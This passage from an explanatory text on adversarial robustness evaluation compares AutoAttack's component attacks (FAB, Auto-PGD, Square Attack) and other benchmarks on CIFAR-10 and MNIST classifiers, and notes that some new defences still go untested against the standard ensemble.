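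FAB accounts for 900 of the 1,900 gradient steps but often adds very little. In Croce and Hein's results, targeted Auto-PGD alone came within 0.3 points of the full ensemble on 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, so FAB cannot have added more than that on those models. Wang's protocol uses Auto-PGD and Square Attack but not FAB.

FAB was more useful on some models with misleading gradients. For one adversarial-training variant whose measured robustness fell sharply in 2020, accuracy was 33.61% under targeted Auto-PGD, 31.19% under FAB, and 29.35% under the whole ensemble. Dropping FAB would save time on typical leaderboard entries but make it easier to overestimate the robustness of unusual ones.

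Other attacks can also beat the ensemble. Talluri cites Margin Decomposition, an attack designed for losses in which one term's gradient dominates, as stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models. This count does not show how large the differences were, and on the leading entries of 2021, the improvement from MultiTargeted was only a few hundredths of a point.

AutoAttack also tests one norm and one budget at a time. Talluri tested leading models against several kinds of perturbation and found a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness. He also cites *MultiRobustBench*, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each and found worst-case accuracy below random guessing. That result depends on the maximum attack strength, since a large enough perturbation can defeat any useful classifier.

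Many new defences are still not evaluated with even this standard test. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) describes the drops that Croce and Hein found, but tests its own defence only with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. It reports 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at a budget of 0.20. In the 2020 re-evaluation, Square Attack did better than every gradient attack on eight of the nine MNIST models and tied on the ninth.
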